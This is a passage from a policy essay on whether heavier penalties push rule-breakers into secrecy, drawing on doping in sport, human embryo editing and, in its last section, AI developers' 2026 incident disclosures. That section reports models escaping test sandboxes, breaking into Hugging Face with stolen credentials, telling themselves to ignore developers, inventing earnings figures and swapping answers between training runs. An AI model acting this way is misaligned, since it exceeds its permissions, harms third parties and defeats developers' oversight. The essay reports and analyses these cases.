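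Winners received $250,000, and beating a world record earned a $1 million bonus. The parent company, Enhanced, sells many of the same substances to the public. It joined the New York Stock Exchange that month at a publicized value of about $1.2 billion, according to Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026). In *We watched the first Enhanced Games live in Las Vegas*, Dowling and Thurston (2026) concluded that the event was closer to a marketing campaign than a sporting competition, designed to send people to the company's website. Open drug use was therefore part of the marketing, and the company stood to gain from it at least as much as the athletes did.

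The openness had limits. Before the Games the company published the share of athletes who had used each type of drug, which SwimSwam's *Enhanced Games Releases PED Usage Data Ahead of Inaugural Competition* listed:

- 91 percent used testosterone.
- 79 percent used human growth hormone.
- 62 percent used stimulants.
- 50 percent used metabolic modulators, mostly to support the other drugs.
- 41 percent used EPO, which boosts endurance.
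- 29 percent used another anabolic steroid.

News reports differed on whom these percentages describe. Marathon Handbook's *Nine in Ten Enhanced Games Athletes Used Testosterone* applied them to all 36 athletes in the company's clinical trial, two of whom competed without drugs, while Euronews (2026) applied them only to athletes who doped. The second reading is more likely, because the percentages correspond to 31, 27, 21, 17, 14 and 10 of the 34 trial athletes who doped, while most of them do not match any whole number out of 36. If that reading is correct, the percentages leave out four athletes who doped outside the trial.

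The company kept each athlete's programme private, so spectators could learn that most of the field had taken testosterone, but not what a particular winner had taken or how much. Before the event, Church reported in *World Aquatics to ban participants of controversial Enhanced Games* that participants would face no drug tests and would not have to declare what they took. Some did so anyway. The British swimmer Ben Proud acknowledged doping, while three event winners said that they had competed without drugs. Those three may well have been telling the truth, but the public had no other evidence of it.

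Some secrecy therefore remained even though the event had no penalty for doping. Medical privacy is an obvious reason. A company that sells drug programmes may also want to keep them secret, much as Warburton guarded his bottle.

The athletes did face penalties elsewhere. In June 2025 swimming's governing body adopted a bylaw that makes anyone who takes part in or supports such events ineligible for its own competitions and activities (World Aquatics, 2025). The bylaw covers coaches, officials and medical staff as well as swimmers, and as written it also applies to a swimmer who enters the Games without taking drugs. It may not survive a challenge, since SwimSwam noted that the Court of Arbitration for Sport has struck down earlier sanctions that went beyond the Code. Athletes still subject to the Code also risked an ordinary doping ban, because anti-doping authorities can use an admission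 as evidence.

These athletes announced their participation, and in some cases their drug use, despite a real threat of exclusion. This is consistent with the four-choice model, because the punishment was probably small for many of them. Kristian Gkolomeev, who won the $1 million bonus, was 32 and had competed at four Olympics without winning a medal. A 19-year-old swimmer with a good chance of an Olympic title would have far more to lose.

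The organizers of the Enhanced Games sought out people willing to dope in public, so the fact that 38 out of 42 did so does not show how many athletes in ordinary sport would dope if the rules allowed it. Nor does anyone know how many of the 38 had doped before. The Games may have brought secret use into the open, or they may have created new use because a company offered money and doctors. More athletes may want to take part. Hunter Armstrong, who said that he had raced without drugs, told Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, that eight national-team swimmers had asked him how to enter the next edition.

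The results are also weak evidence of how much athletes gain from doping, which would help to predict how large a penalty it takes to stop them. Only Gkolomeev beat a world record, by 0.07 seconds, and he wore a type of swimsuit that the Olympics have long banned. Reason's *The Enhanced Games Proved Enhancement Works but Youth Works Better* (2026) pointed out that many older competitors did better than they had when they were younger. But these were chosen athletes with a financial incentive, and the conflict in Iran cut their planned ten weeks of training and treatment to eight, according to GearJunkie. Comparing them with official records is also flawed because, if the 2011 surveys are even roughly right, some athletes in ordinary competition were doping too.

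### Doubling the ban

On 1 January 2015, a revised World Anti-Doping Code raised the standard ban for a first serious violation from two years to four. It also gave more leeway to athletes who had doped unintentionally or who cooperated with investigators, as The Regulatory Review's *WADA Extends the First Doping Offense Ban to 4 Years* (2013) reported.

A longer ban could hardly reduce boasting in a sport where dopers already kept their doping secret. Like the profit-seeking company in the earlier illustration, an athlete can benefit from a breach that stays hidden. The main effects of the longer ban might therefore have been that some athletes gave up doping and others hid it more carefully.

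Neither effect is easy to see in the test results. According to Lauritzen and Solheim, samples rose 35 percent between 2012 and 2019, from 206,391 to 278,047, while positive samples rose only 6 percent, from 2,549 to 2,702. The positive share fell from about 1.24 to 0.97 percent.

Lauritzen and Solheim suggest that more frequent testing may have discouraged athletes from doping. The longer ban could have done the same. But the share of positive tests would also have fallen if dopers got better at evading the tests, or if the extra samples came mainly from athletes unlikely to dope. Even a real fall in doping could not be attributed to the ban alone, because testing and punishment both increased during these years.

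The detection rate also depends on whether it is measured per sample or per athlete. Lauritzen and Solheim give the example of twenty athletes who provide 200 samples in a year, one of which is positive. The rate is 0.5 percent of samples but 5 percent of athletes. If testers take more samples from the same athletes, the first figure can fall while the second stays the same.

Some experts doubted from the start that the longer ban would work. Jens Evald, a former chair of Anti-Doping Denmark, called the doubling a question of sports politics and said that in all studies, tighter sanctions had failed to prevent violations as expected. This was a prediction, since *The Intensified Fight Against Doping* (Christiansen and Gleaves, 2015) quoted him two months after the new Code took effect. "All studies" is too strong a claim about punishment in general, because high fines deterred cartels in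 the laboratory and harsher penalties reduced reoffending among drunk drivers.

Evald may still have been right about sport, because the expected penalty depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that 30 percent of the 440 athletes who gave samples in Daegu had doped in the past year, in line with the cautious estimate. Testers would then have caught 2 of about 132 dopers, or 1.5 percent. At that rate, lengthening the ban by two years adds about 11 days to the expected penalty from the event's tests. The same calculation for Doha, using 45 percent, gives a detection rate of 8 percent and adds about 58 days. The true figures are higher because athletes also face tests during the rest of the year. But Lauritzen and Solheim cite an estimate that athletes must believe they face at least a 30 percent chance of punishment before sanctions become a credible threat.

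The increase in punishment may also have been smaller than it looks. Careers in elite sport are short, and a two-year ban may already end the career of a 33-year-old athlete. Two more years then add nothing to the punishment, just as a higher fine had no effect on Stanley's driver once it exceeded everything he had to lose. The longer ban should matter most to younger athletes who could have returned after two years but not after four.

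German cyclists and track and field athletes considered longer bans an effective deterrent and higher fines a much weaker one, according to *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime*. This suggests that athletes fear bans more than fines, though their opinions about what deters others may not match their own conduct. Long bans may also seem more persuasive to athletes who never intended to dope than to those who have worked out how to pass a test.

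### Shorter bans for prompt admission

Any rise in admissions after 2015 could have come from the sanction rules rather than from greater openness among athletes. Under the rules in force until the end of 2026, an athlete who admits a violation early can take a year off the ban, but only if the ban would otherwise be four years or more, as the law firm Global Sports Advocates explains. A heavier starting penalty can therefore produce more admissions by making athletes eligible for this reduction.

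The 2027 Code extends the discount for early admission to shorter bans. It keeps the four-year ban for intentional doping and adds new levels of punishment below it, according to Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*. Athletes facing less than four years will get a 25 percent reduction if they admit the violation and accept the penalty within 20 days of the charge letter, so a two-year ban would become 18 months. The reduction is proportionally the same as the year taken off a four-year ban.

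These athletes already know that the authority has a case against them. Their admissions save the cost of a hearing but seldom reveal an unknown breach, as a true self-reporting discount is meant to do. The Code also rewards athletes who help the authorities in other ways, and their evidence about teammates, coaches or doctors is more likely to expose hidden doping.

An admission is not always reliable evidence of intent, either. The Conversation warned before the 2015 change that an athlete who wanted a shorter ban might have to spend several thousand pounds on arbitration, with the burden of proof on the athlete and little chance of success. Someone who took a banned substance by accident might sensibly admit the charge in return for a shorter ban. Counts of admissions therefore include both guilty athletes who want a shorter ban and people who cannot afford to contest the charge.

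### Whether the data can isolate the effect of the longer ban

The surveys cannot fill the gap that the test results leave. The difference between the 30 to 57 percent from 2011 and the 6.5 to 9.2 percent that American athletes reported in 2020 does not show that the four-year ban worked. The athletes in 2011 came from many countries and answered a randomized question, while the Americans in 2020 answered a direct one. In the German study, the choice of question alone changed the estimate by a factor of 34.

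Pooling more studies helps only if the studies are comparable. Sagoe and colleagues had data from 2003 to 2022, but they grouped studies by type of athlete, number of sports and the period the question covered, and did not estimate a trend over time. Ulrich and colleagues said in 2023 that their figures did not show how common doping is today, and suggested repeating the either/or survey at a current international event. Even a repeat would need care, because better testing, the exposure of state-backed doping in Russia and new drugs have affected sport since 2011.

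A laboratory could also have applied one modern test to comparable stored samples from 2014 and 2015, so that improvements in detection would not distort the comparison. Samples can be stored for only ten years, so the last ones from the era of the two-year ban were due to expire by the end of 2024. Retests done before then might still help, provided the laboratories did not choose samples mainly because they looked suspicious.

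There is therefore strong evidence that athletes dope in secret under threat of serious punishment. It comes from retests as well as surveys, and it holds despite the dispute over the exact numbers for Daegu. There is only weak evidence that doubling the ban made fewer athletes dope or made dopers hide more carefully. A policymaker can reasonably cite sport as a warning that hidden violations may be widespread even when the penalty is severe, but not as proof that increasing the penalty caused them.

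## Embryo editing: He Jiankui, Denis Rebrikov and those who followed

Surveys and retests show that many athletes dope in secret, but not what any particular athlete would have done under a lighter ban. The evidence on embryo editing instead comes from a few named people whose words and actions journalists followed closely. China also toughened its response abruptly. Its rule had carried no punishment, but it imposed a prison sentence in 2019 and created a specific crime in 2021. However, these people are too few to estimate a rate from, and each had their own reasons for speaking or keeping quiet.

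Many countries treat editing an embryo in a dish differently from transferring the edited embryo to a womb. *Technical Problems and Ethical Concerns Regarding Gene Editing in Human Germlines* counts at least 11 countries, including China, the United States and Britain, that allow embryo editing for purposes other than reproduction. The transfer matters because any resulting child can pass the changes, which scientists call germline edits, on to later generations, along with any mistakes.

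### He Jiankui hid the work and planned the publicity

In 2003 China's health and science ministries issued guidelines that forbade researchers to implant edited embryos in people. Scientific American's *Russian Biologist Plans More CRISPR-Edited Babies* pointed out that the ban carried no penalties. According to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*, officials do not always apply such guidelines evenly, especially in regions with extra freedom to pursue economic growth. He Jiankui worked in one such region, Shenzhen.

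He Jiankui had little reason to fear penalties, so that fear does not fully explain why he kept part of his research secret. In July 2017 he spoke at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York about the safety of editing mouse, monkey and human embryos. Only his confidants heard about the pregnancies.

Metzl, then a member of the World Health Organization's advisory committee on genome editing, accused He Jiankui in *Has the Third CRISPR Baby Already Been Born?* of lying about what he was doing and of lacking approval from the ethics board where the procedure took place. Investigators said that He Jiankui had forged the ethical review documents, according to Sixth Tone. Forgery is active concealment rather than just silence, and he resorted to it when the ban itself carried no penalty for him.

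He also expected praise. In an application for ethical approval, he predicted that the project would stand out in an intensifying international competition and would be more significant than in vitro fertilization (IVF), which had earned a Nobel Prize in 2010. He gave the Associated Press copies of his unpublished paper for a story it was preparing, and he spent months on his promotional videos.

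The timing explains how one person could want both secrecy and fame. Before the twins were born, a leak might have led the hospital, the university or an official to stop the experiment. Afterwards, nobody could undo it. He may also have wanted to keep rivals from doing it first. The evidence does not distinguish between these motives, but neither involves avoiding fines or prison. A violator may hide a breach to keep others from preventing it, even when nobody would punish it. The four-choice model leaves out this motive because it treats a breach as instantaneous, so nobody has time to intervene.

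### From acclaim to prison

The leak came on 25 November 2018, when MIT Technology Review revealed the project. At first the reaction in China was what he had hoped for. The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, hailed a milestone, according to Metzl, but as condemnation grew, praise for the work disappeared from Chinese websites. More than 300 scientists signed a statement denouncing it. The penalties then built up over a year:

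- On 28 November he faced intense questioning at a summit in Hong Kong, where he disclosed a second pregnancy.
- On 29 November the science ministry imposed sanctions on those involved.
- In January 2019 his university dismissed him. That month the Journal of the American Medical Association rejected his paper on the twins, which it had sent to 11 reviewers.
- In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of about $430,000.

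The court had no law against embryo editing to apply, so it convicted He Jiankui of offering illegal medical services. Sixth Tone reported that many legal experts thought this stretched the law. Prosecutors had mostly used that offence against people who gave dangerous treatments, and it was debatable whether a largely theoretical risk to the children counted as the "serious consequences" that the court found.

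He Jiankui therefore announced his breach when the rules stated no penalty, and the state created a heavy one afterwards. His case fits the first half of the claim, that violators boast when punishment is unlikely or mild, although he waited until nobody could stop him. It cannot test the second half, that harsher sanctions lead violators to conceal, because he faced no stated penalty when he chose to speak. After his conviction, scientists in China could no longer assume that a rule without a stated penalty was safe to break.

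### Rebrikov spoke before he acted

Denis Rebrikov ran a genome-editing laboratory at Russia's largest state fertility clinic, the Kulakov centre in Moscow. He first discussed editing embryos at a conference in Kazan in October 2018, almost a month before the news from China. Cohen reports in *Embattled Russian scientist sharpens plans to create gene-edited babies* that the hall held 500 people and nobody asked about ethics. Rebrikov's team had altered the same gene as He Jiankui, CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells, but in abnormal embryos that could not have become children. Rebrikov did not mention pregnancies.

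After the scandal, Rebrikov became more ambitious in public. In February 2019 he told a student journal club that he wanted to create babies with the edited gene, and in June he told Nature that he was considering implanting embryos by the end of the year if he could get approval. Rebrikov spoke openly even though He Jiankui had by then lost his university post and was under investigation.

Rebrikov had less to fear in Russia, though he could not be sure. The country restricted genetic engineering in most circumstances, but it was unclear whether the restriction covered embryos or how anyone would enforce it, and the rules on fertility treatment did not mention editing. Rebrikov told Nature that he was tempted to go ahead before the government settled the matter: "I think I'm crazy enough to do it." But he planned to seek approval from three government agencies first, to reduce the chance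 of being punished.

A few days later, Rebrikov clarified in Cohen's *Russian geneticist answers challenges to his plan to make gene-edited babies* that he did not want to move forward until ethics committees and regulators had approved. No official had told him to stop or keep quiet. He thought the hostility towards He Jiankui would fade if the twins stayed healthy, and he quoted a Russian saying that whoever succeeds is right.

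That summer Rebrikov turned from HIV to inherited deafness and told New Scientist that five couples were interested (*Five couples lined up for CRISPR babies to avoid deafness*). His new target was a mutation in GJB2, a gene that cells in the inner ear need. If both parents have two faulty copies, every embryo inherits the fault, so doctors cannot select a healthy one, as they can with most inherited diseases. Editing would be the only way for such a couple to have a hearing child from their own eggs and sperm.

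Rebrikov told the Russian magazine N+1 that he talked so freely because publicity would keep his team from taking a step that people would object to later (Loseva, 2019, *In edit mode*). He said that if the authorities banned the experiment, they would have to explain why, and he thought the resulting discussion would be useful to science.

The health ministry responded in October 2019, calling permission for clinical use "a premature and irresponsible measure". Igor Korobko, who headed its science department, told Cohen that the work was not prohibited, but he doubted that the ministry's ethics committee would approve a trial. Within days Rebrikov promised, in an e-mail that Scientific American published, that he would "definitely not transfer an edited embryo without the permission of the regulator". The WHO committee praised the ministry's statement as a reassuring example, according to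 *WHO Commends Russian Response to Proposed Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Brennan, 2019).

The project continued in public. In 2020, after an international commission judged the technique too unsafe for use, Rebrikov told New Scientist that he still planned to help a deaf couple have a hearing baby, as Robitzki reported in *Russian Scientist Still Plotting to Create More CRISPR Babies*. In May 2021 his team presented the project's results, which were poor, at a conference in Moscow.

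CRISPR, the editing tool, cuts DNA at a chosen point. To repair GJB2, the embryo then has to mend the cut by copying a correct piece of DNA that the researchers supply. Spasskaya (2021), in *News of the "deaf project"*, described what happened:

- The tool cut the gene in almost every case.
- The embryos hardly ever used the piece of DNA supplied for the repair.
- In the first experiment, every embryo lost one copy of chromosome 13 or a large part of it. The team blamed the dose and said that it had avoided the problem in a second round.
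- The team had not yet checked for accidental cuts elsewhere in the DNA.

The team had no eggs with the deafness mutation to repair, so it was still practising in reverse, by trying to introduce the mutation into healthy embryos. Andrey Krivoy, the researcher who gave the talk, estimated that perfecting the system and checking its safety would take another two years.

There appears to be no later public report of results and no sign that Rebrikov has transferred an embryo. His career did not visibly suffer. A Russian transcript, *Воскрешение вымерших и генетические манипуляции* ("Reviving extinct species and genetic manipulation"), introduces him as vice-rector for research at Pirogov University. The transcript is undated, though it discusses the supposed revival of an extinct wolf, a 2025 news story. It is a weak source for his current post, but it suggests that he had not become an outcast.

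### Whether Rebrikov withdrew under threat

*Technical Problems and Ethical Concerns* attributes Rebrikov's change of target to protests and pressure from scientists. Rebrikov changed his target in July 2019 and promised in October to wait for the regulator. The Chinese court did not sentence He Jiankui to prison until December, so the dates do not support the idea that the sentence made Rebrikov back down. Rebrikov continued to give interviews about the same plan after the sentence.

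Rebrikov's change of target also does not look like a retreat. In June 2019, before most of the criticism, he told Cohen that the HIV experiment was only a proof of concept. It required HIV-positive women for whom no drugs worked. He estimated that there were about 30 in Russia, only some of whom would want to become pregnant. If he could not find one, he said, he would look for couples with an inherited condition, such as deafness. He did not find a suitable woman, but he told Nature in October that he was still looking and had not given up on CCR5.

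The deafness project soon ran short of patients too. The first woman to consider it, whom N+1 called Alina, pulled out before giving any eggs. She told Loseva that another maternity leave would damage her career and the family's finances. She also said she was waiting for a cochlear implant and doubted her employer would allow her so much sick leave. Sergey Kutsev, the health ministry's chief adviser on genetics, publicly urged the couple to withdraw, but that seems to have made no difference. By 2021 Rebrikov had nobody willing to go ahead.

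Rebrikov also lacked a working method, although his statements to journalists suggested otherwise. In September 2019 he planned to apply to the ministry within a month, but Vechnaya Molodost (2019) reported that an embryologist in his group thought the safety checks would take about a year. In June 2019 he had also expected to post results on accidental cuts within a month, but his team had still not done those checks in May 2021.

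Fear of punishment probably influenced him somewhat, since he gave it as a reason for seeking approval. But it led him to ask permission rather than give up or hide his work. Once he had asked, the most likely bad outcome was a refusal.

By October 2019 Rebrikov had stopped answering most requests from the media and no longer offered a timetable. According to Cohen, he had grown tired of journalists who misrepresented his work. Nature, for example, reported that he had begun editing a deaf woman's eggs, but corrected its article after Loseva found in *False start* that she had only given blood. Without Cohen's explanation, a reader might conclude that the threat of punishment had silenced him.

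Rebrikov's case is poor evidence for any theory about what penalties do, because he never had to choose between obeying, going ahead in secret and going abroad. He would have faced that choice if he had had a reliable method, a willing couple and a firm refusal from the ministry.

### Announcing a plan and announcing a deed

Rebrikov, often described as the second He Jiankui, announced embryo editing that he wanted to do, whereas He Jiankui announced editing he had already done. An announcement after the fact gives the authority evidence for a prosecution but no chance to prevent the harm. Announcing a plan gives the authority time to refuse, write a rule or warn the patients, and usually there is nothing to punish because no breach has occurred yet.

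Announcing a plan can bring much of the publicity of carrying it out, at little risk. Mikhail Skoblov, a geneticist who opposed the experiment, told Loseva that Rebrikov could not lose, because if the ministry refused, he could say he had done all he could and blame it. Rebrikov denied seeking attention and said he had only answered the journalists who called. Whatever his motives, Nature's report made a little-known geneticist famous before he had a method that worked. Announcements of plans are therefore a poor guide to how many breaches are coming.

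This also means that a severe penalty for the act need not silence people who talk about their plans. It may even encourage them to come forward, because permission is worth more when going ahead without it is dangerous. The four-choice model left out the option of applying for permission. The company in the earlier illustration gained 10 from the act in private and another 4 from publicity. If it has a one in five chance of getting permission, applying is worth a fifth of 14, or 2.8, whatever the penalty, as long as the company obeys a refusal.

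When the company could not apply for approval, it hid its breach at penalties up to 70, but with that option, applying is the better choice at penalties above 42. If the chance of approval is one in two, applying is worth 7, and the company does not hide at any penalty above 14.

The result depends on the authority being better at catching refused applicants than other companies. Otherwise, a company could apply, be refused and then hide the breach anyway. But by applying, a company shows the authority whom to watch. At the higher detection rates from the earlier illustration, 80 percent for silence and 60 percent for hiding, refused applicants do better to obey at any penalty above 14. Rebrikov was in a similar position. By late 2019 journalists were tracking down his patients, and he could hardly have arranged a secret pregnancy at his own clinic.

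If an authority would never approve anything, applying has no value. Would-be violators then have no reason to identify themselves, and the company goes back to hiding at penalties up to 70. A ban with no route to approval may still be right if the act is dangerous enough, but the authority loses this source of information.

### Stricter rules in China and unsettled ones in Russia

In mid-2019 China issued regulations that officials could enforce more directly than ministry guidelines, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a comparison of national laws on reproductive technology. In December 2020 it added a crime to Article 336 of its criminal code. Since 1 March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal can face up to seven years in prison if the circumstances are serious.

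In July 2024 China's science ministry described all clinical research on germline editing as "irresponsible and not permitted" in a new ethics guideline (Wei, 2024, *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*). Under the guideline, regulators could still consider such research once scientists understand the risks and alternatives, the technique is safe and effective, and society broadly agrees.

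Russia did much less. In 2021 its rules on embryo editing were still in what Spasskaya called a legal "gray zone". The ministry had said it was too early to permit embryo editing but had not made it a crime. *Human Genome Editing* (2024), an article in a Russian law journal, was still setting out possible approaches to regulation and the next steps.

Nobody in China or Russia is known to have produced a child from an edited embryo since He Jiankui's experiment. China's new criminal law could explain the record there, but Russia has the same record without such a law, so other causes must be able to produce it too. The technique may be too hard, or doctors may be unwilling to risk harming a child. The comparison is crude, because China has far more laboratories than Russia and at least one scientist who was willing to act. Still, it shows that the absence of announcements is, by itself, weak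 evidence about the Chinese law's effect.

The opinion article in Sixth Tone called criminal prosecution effective but blunt, and argued that China also needed national ethics committees for sensitive research. In He Jiankui's case, a local hospital could supposedly approve an experiment of worldwide importance, which made a forged approval more useful. A national committee's approval would have been harder to forge, and the committee would also have given an ambitious scientist someone to ask.

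He Jiankui's punishment may have made some scientists more guarded about their opinions. A journalist in Boston reported in a 2026 column that researchers who favoured a more relaxed approach to embryo editing were still too timid to say so. The Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of heritable editing, excerpted the column. The journalist assumed that the researchers had He Jiankui's fate in mind. If so, the penalty has silenced people who have done nothing illegal, which is harmful because an authority learns less about who might want to break the rule. But keeping an unpopular opinion private is very different from running a secret experiment, and fear of colleagues' disapproval would explain the researchers' silence equally well.

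### Companies that say they will ask first

By 2025 the most visible advocates of embryo editing were American start-ups, which said openly that they hoped to offer the procedure though the United States effectively bans it. Undark's account of a meeting of enthusiasts described an "accelerating commercial push", and Undark (2026) named Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as companies that had been considering embryo editing.

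Preventive has the most money. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 the company had raised $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) quotes a statement by Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, that preventive editing could be one of the century's most important health technologies "if proven to be safe".

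Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur who had announced her apparent marriage to He Jiankui and then their separation, started Manhattan Genomics in August 2025. She planned to test the method on monkeys and then, if regulators approved, on human embryos. The company had closed by March 2026, when she launched a successor, Origin Genomics. Its launch statement promised that it would operate only in the United States and put its research under an independent ethics board. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that in September the company was testing its technology on cells in New York and hoped to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

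He Jiankui's imprisonment has not frightened these people into silence. They have good reasons to talk, because a start-up has to attract investors and scientists, and later parents who trust it with a child. It also needs politicians to change the law, and it can't achieve that in secret. Most of the benefit therefore depends on publicity, as it does for the fame-seeking scientist in the earlier model.

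Their openness has also carried little risk so far, because none of them is known to have started a pregnancy, and research on cells and animals is legal. Like Rebrikov, they have announced plans. Their promises to wait for approval have not yet been tested, as they would be if one of them had a method it trusted, investors who were losing patience and a government that still refused.

Two of the companies, Bootstrap Bio, which stopped work in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics, cited money problems and internal conflict for their closures, according to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Tie blamed a dispute with her co-founder. No prosecutor was involved, so neither closure should count as a success for criminal penalties. The ban may have contributed indirectly, since investors are less willing to fund a product that nobody can legally sell, and a company cannot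 get far in raising money by hiding what it does.

Laboratory research has meanwhile continued openly. In September 2026, scientists from Columbia University and the Czech institute IOCB Prague published a study of how early human embryos repair their DNA, the step at which Rebrikov's team had failed. A press release from IOCB Prague (2026) presented it as groundwork for correcting genes in embryos one day. Rules that permit laboratory work on embryos let scientists study the subject and publish their results without starting a forbidden pregnancy. The same knowledge would also help someone who intended to start one.

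### The evidence for secret births and for work abroad

Rebrikov argued that bans only move the work elsewhere. "We can't stop progress with words on paper," he told Cohen, and he suggested that researchers could go to islands in the Pacific if their own countries stopped them. This is a reasonable prediction, because such an experiment needs only a fertility clinic and a modest laboratory, and the rules vary widely between countries. But there was no evidence that bans had already moved the work elsewhere, and Rebrikov did not go to an island himself.

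The more recent evidence is also thin. The founder of Bootstrap Bio said in 2024 that a venture capitalist had flown him to Honduras, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. That suggests somebody was interested in a foreign base, but not that the company moved there or that the American ban was the reason. Origin Genomics has made the opposite promise.

The best-known suspicion of a secret birth concerns He Jiankui's second patient. In July 2019 Metzl worked out that a third edited child must be due or already born. Metzl thought it most likely that the child existed and that the Chinese government was enforcing an "information blockade", but admitted that this was a guess and that the pregnancy might have ended. The authorities had confirmed the pregnancy in January, and state media reported the birth in December, when the court passed sentence.

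He Jiankui had disclosed the pregnancy himself before any court punished him, and the state then withheld news of the birth. It may have wanted to protect the family, its own reputation or both. The case shows that a government can keep the birth of an edited child quiet for months while people around the world are looking for it, but it does not show that a penalty led a scientist to hide his work, which is what the claim predicts.

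No other secret birth has come to light, but this is only limited evidence that none has occurred. An edited child looks like any other, and only a search of the child's DNA, preferably alongside the parents', would reveal the edit. He Jiankui also kept the twins secret until after their birth, although dozens of people knew or suspected, and the story came out only shortly before he planned to announce it. Someone who never planned to announce a birth would have fewer reasons to talk to journalists, publicists and colleagues abroad.

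But such a person would have fewer reasons to do it, since it would not bring fame. The parents would still benefit in private. Alina and her husband were excited by the prospect of a hearing child and had no interest in scientific priority, and wealthier parents might pay a great deal for a similar promise. A clinic could treat them discreetly and keep the fee. If a ban drives embryo editing underground, it is therefore more likely to be found in a private clinic with paying patients than in the laboratory of another He Jiankui.

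Such a clinic would still face the technical problems that Rebrikov's team reported, but they might not stop it. He Jiankui went ahead even though, as his own slides at the Hong Kong summit showed, neither twin had the exact mutation he had intended, and in one of them the editing had changed only one of the two copies of the gene. A clinic that does not intend to seek approval may use a method that a regulator would reject as too unreliable, and parents who have paid for a secret procedure have nobody to complain to if it goes wrong.

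## What AI developers disclose today, and what it costs them

A clinic could hide an edited child more easily than an AI company can hide a model that has broken into someone else's computers. Yet since the summer of 2026, AI developers have themselves reported break-ins, escapes from test environments and models that can attack well-defended systems. No law yet punishes these events as red-line violations, so the reports show how companies behave when admitting such events carries almost no direct penalty.

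### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, might have the answers to the test, and broke in with stolen credentials. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, joined the attack.

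The proposed red line that comes closest to fitting this case is the ban on AI systems that carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. Lawyers could dispute whether the damage was serious, since OpenAI reported that the models had seen only limited private data.

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, so OpenAI did not quite reveal this breach itself. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own agents had taken part in the attack, and it made this public within days. Staying silent would have been risky, since Hugging Face had traced more than 17,000 automated actions and might have worked out where they came from. A company that owns up at that stage gives up less than one that reveals something nobody was looking for.

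By disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could also explain that nobody had told its models to carry it out. That may help it legally, because the main federal law on computer crime generally punishes intentional access. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. But by saying that nobody ordered the attack, OpenAI also admits that it could not control its own models.

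OpenAI gained influence over policy as well. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which OpenAI had previously opposed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* then used the incident to argue for stronger industry-wide security standards. Those standards would also bind its competitors, and OpenAI had already begun paying for better containment.

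OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked four other services but did not name them, Fortune (2026) reported in August.

### Incidents that OpenAI could have kept quiet

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, which Fried and Sabin (2026) described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Most had happened inside its own training and testing, so it had more choice about whether to mention them. They included the following:

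- An unreleased model wrote notes to itself that included directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected notes.
- A model searched public code for leaked access keys to online services, then invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.
- Models in supposedly separate training runs used an internal file store to exchange answers.

The earliest of the six dated from the previous October, so the public learned of it about eleven months later. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was publishing voluntarily because the industry had no disclosure standards. He hoped the reports would "inform shared standards and regulations". The benefit he described was again influence over policy, along with a reputation for candour.

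OpenAI also promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer, and legal obligations may delay the details. The cases that take longest are therefore the ones most likely to have harmed someone who could sue. The delay also has an innocent reason, since a victim may need time to fix a flaw before other attackers hear of it.

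Nine days later OpenAI reported a new escape. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

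OpenAI disclosed this escape within a week, and nothing suggests that an outsider had noticed it. It is the clearest case here of a company announcing something it could have concealed. The disclosure was embarrassing because OpenAI had announced tighter controls only a month earlier. It may also have been incomplete, since the research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not respond to questions about this.

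The cost of fixing a problem is separate from the consequences of disclosing it, though the two are easily confused. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It put the computing needed for monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing being monitored. OpenAI would have faced the same expense and delays if it had made the repairs in secret. Disclosure adds public pressure to make the repairs and gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

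Other companies have disclosed less. In July KQED counted only OpenAI and Anthropic among frontier developers that had publicly reported a containment failure, and warned that the others' silence did not prove they had avoided one. In August Meta also reported a failure, saying that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company made a configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

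### Reports of what a model can do

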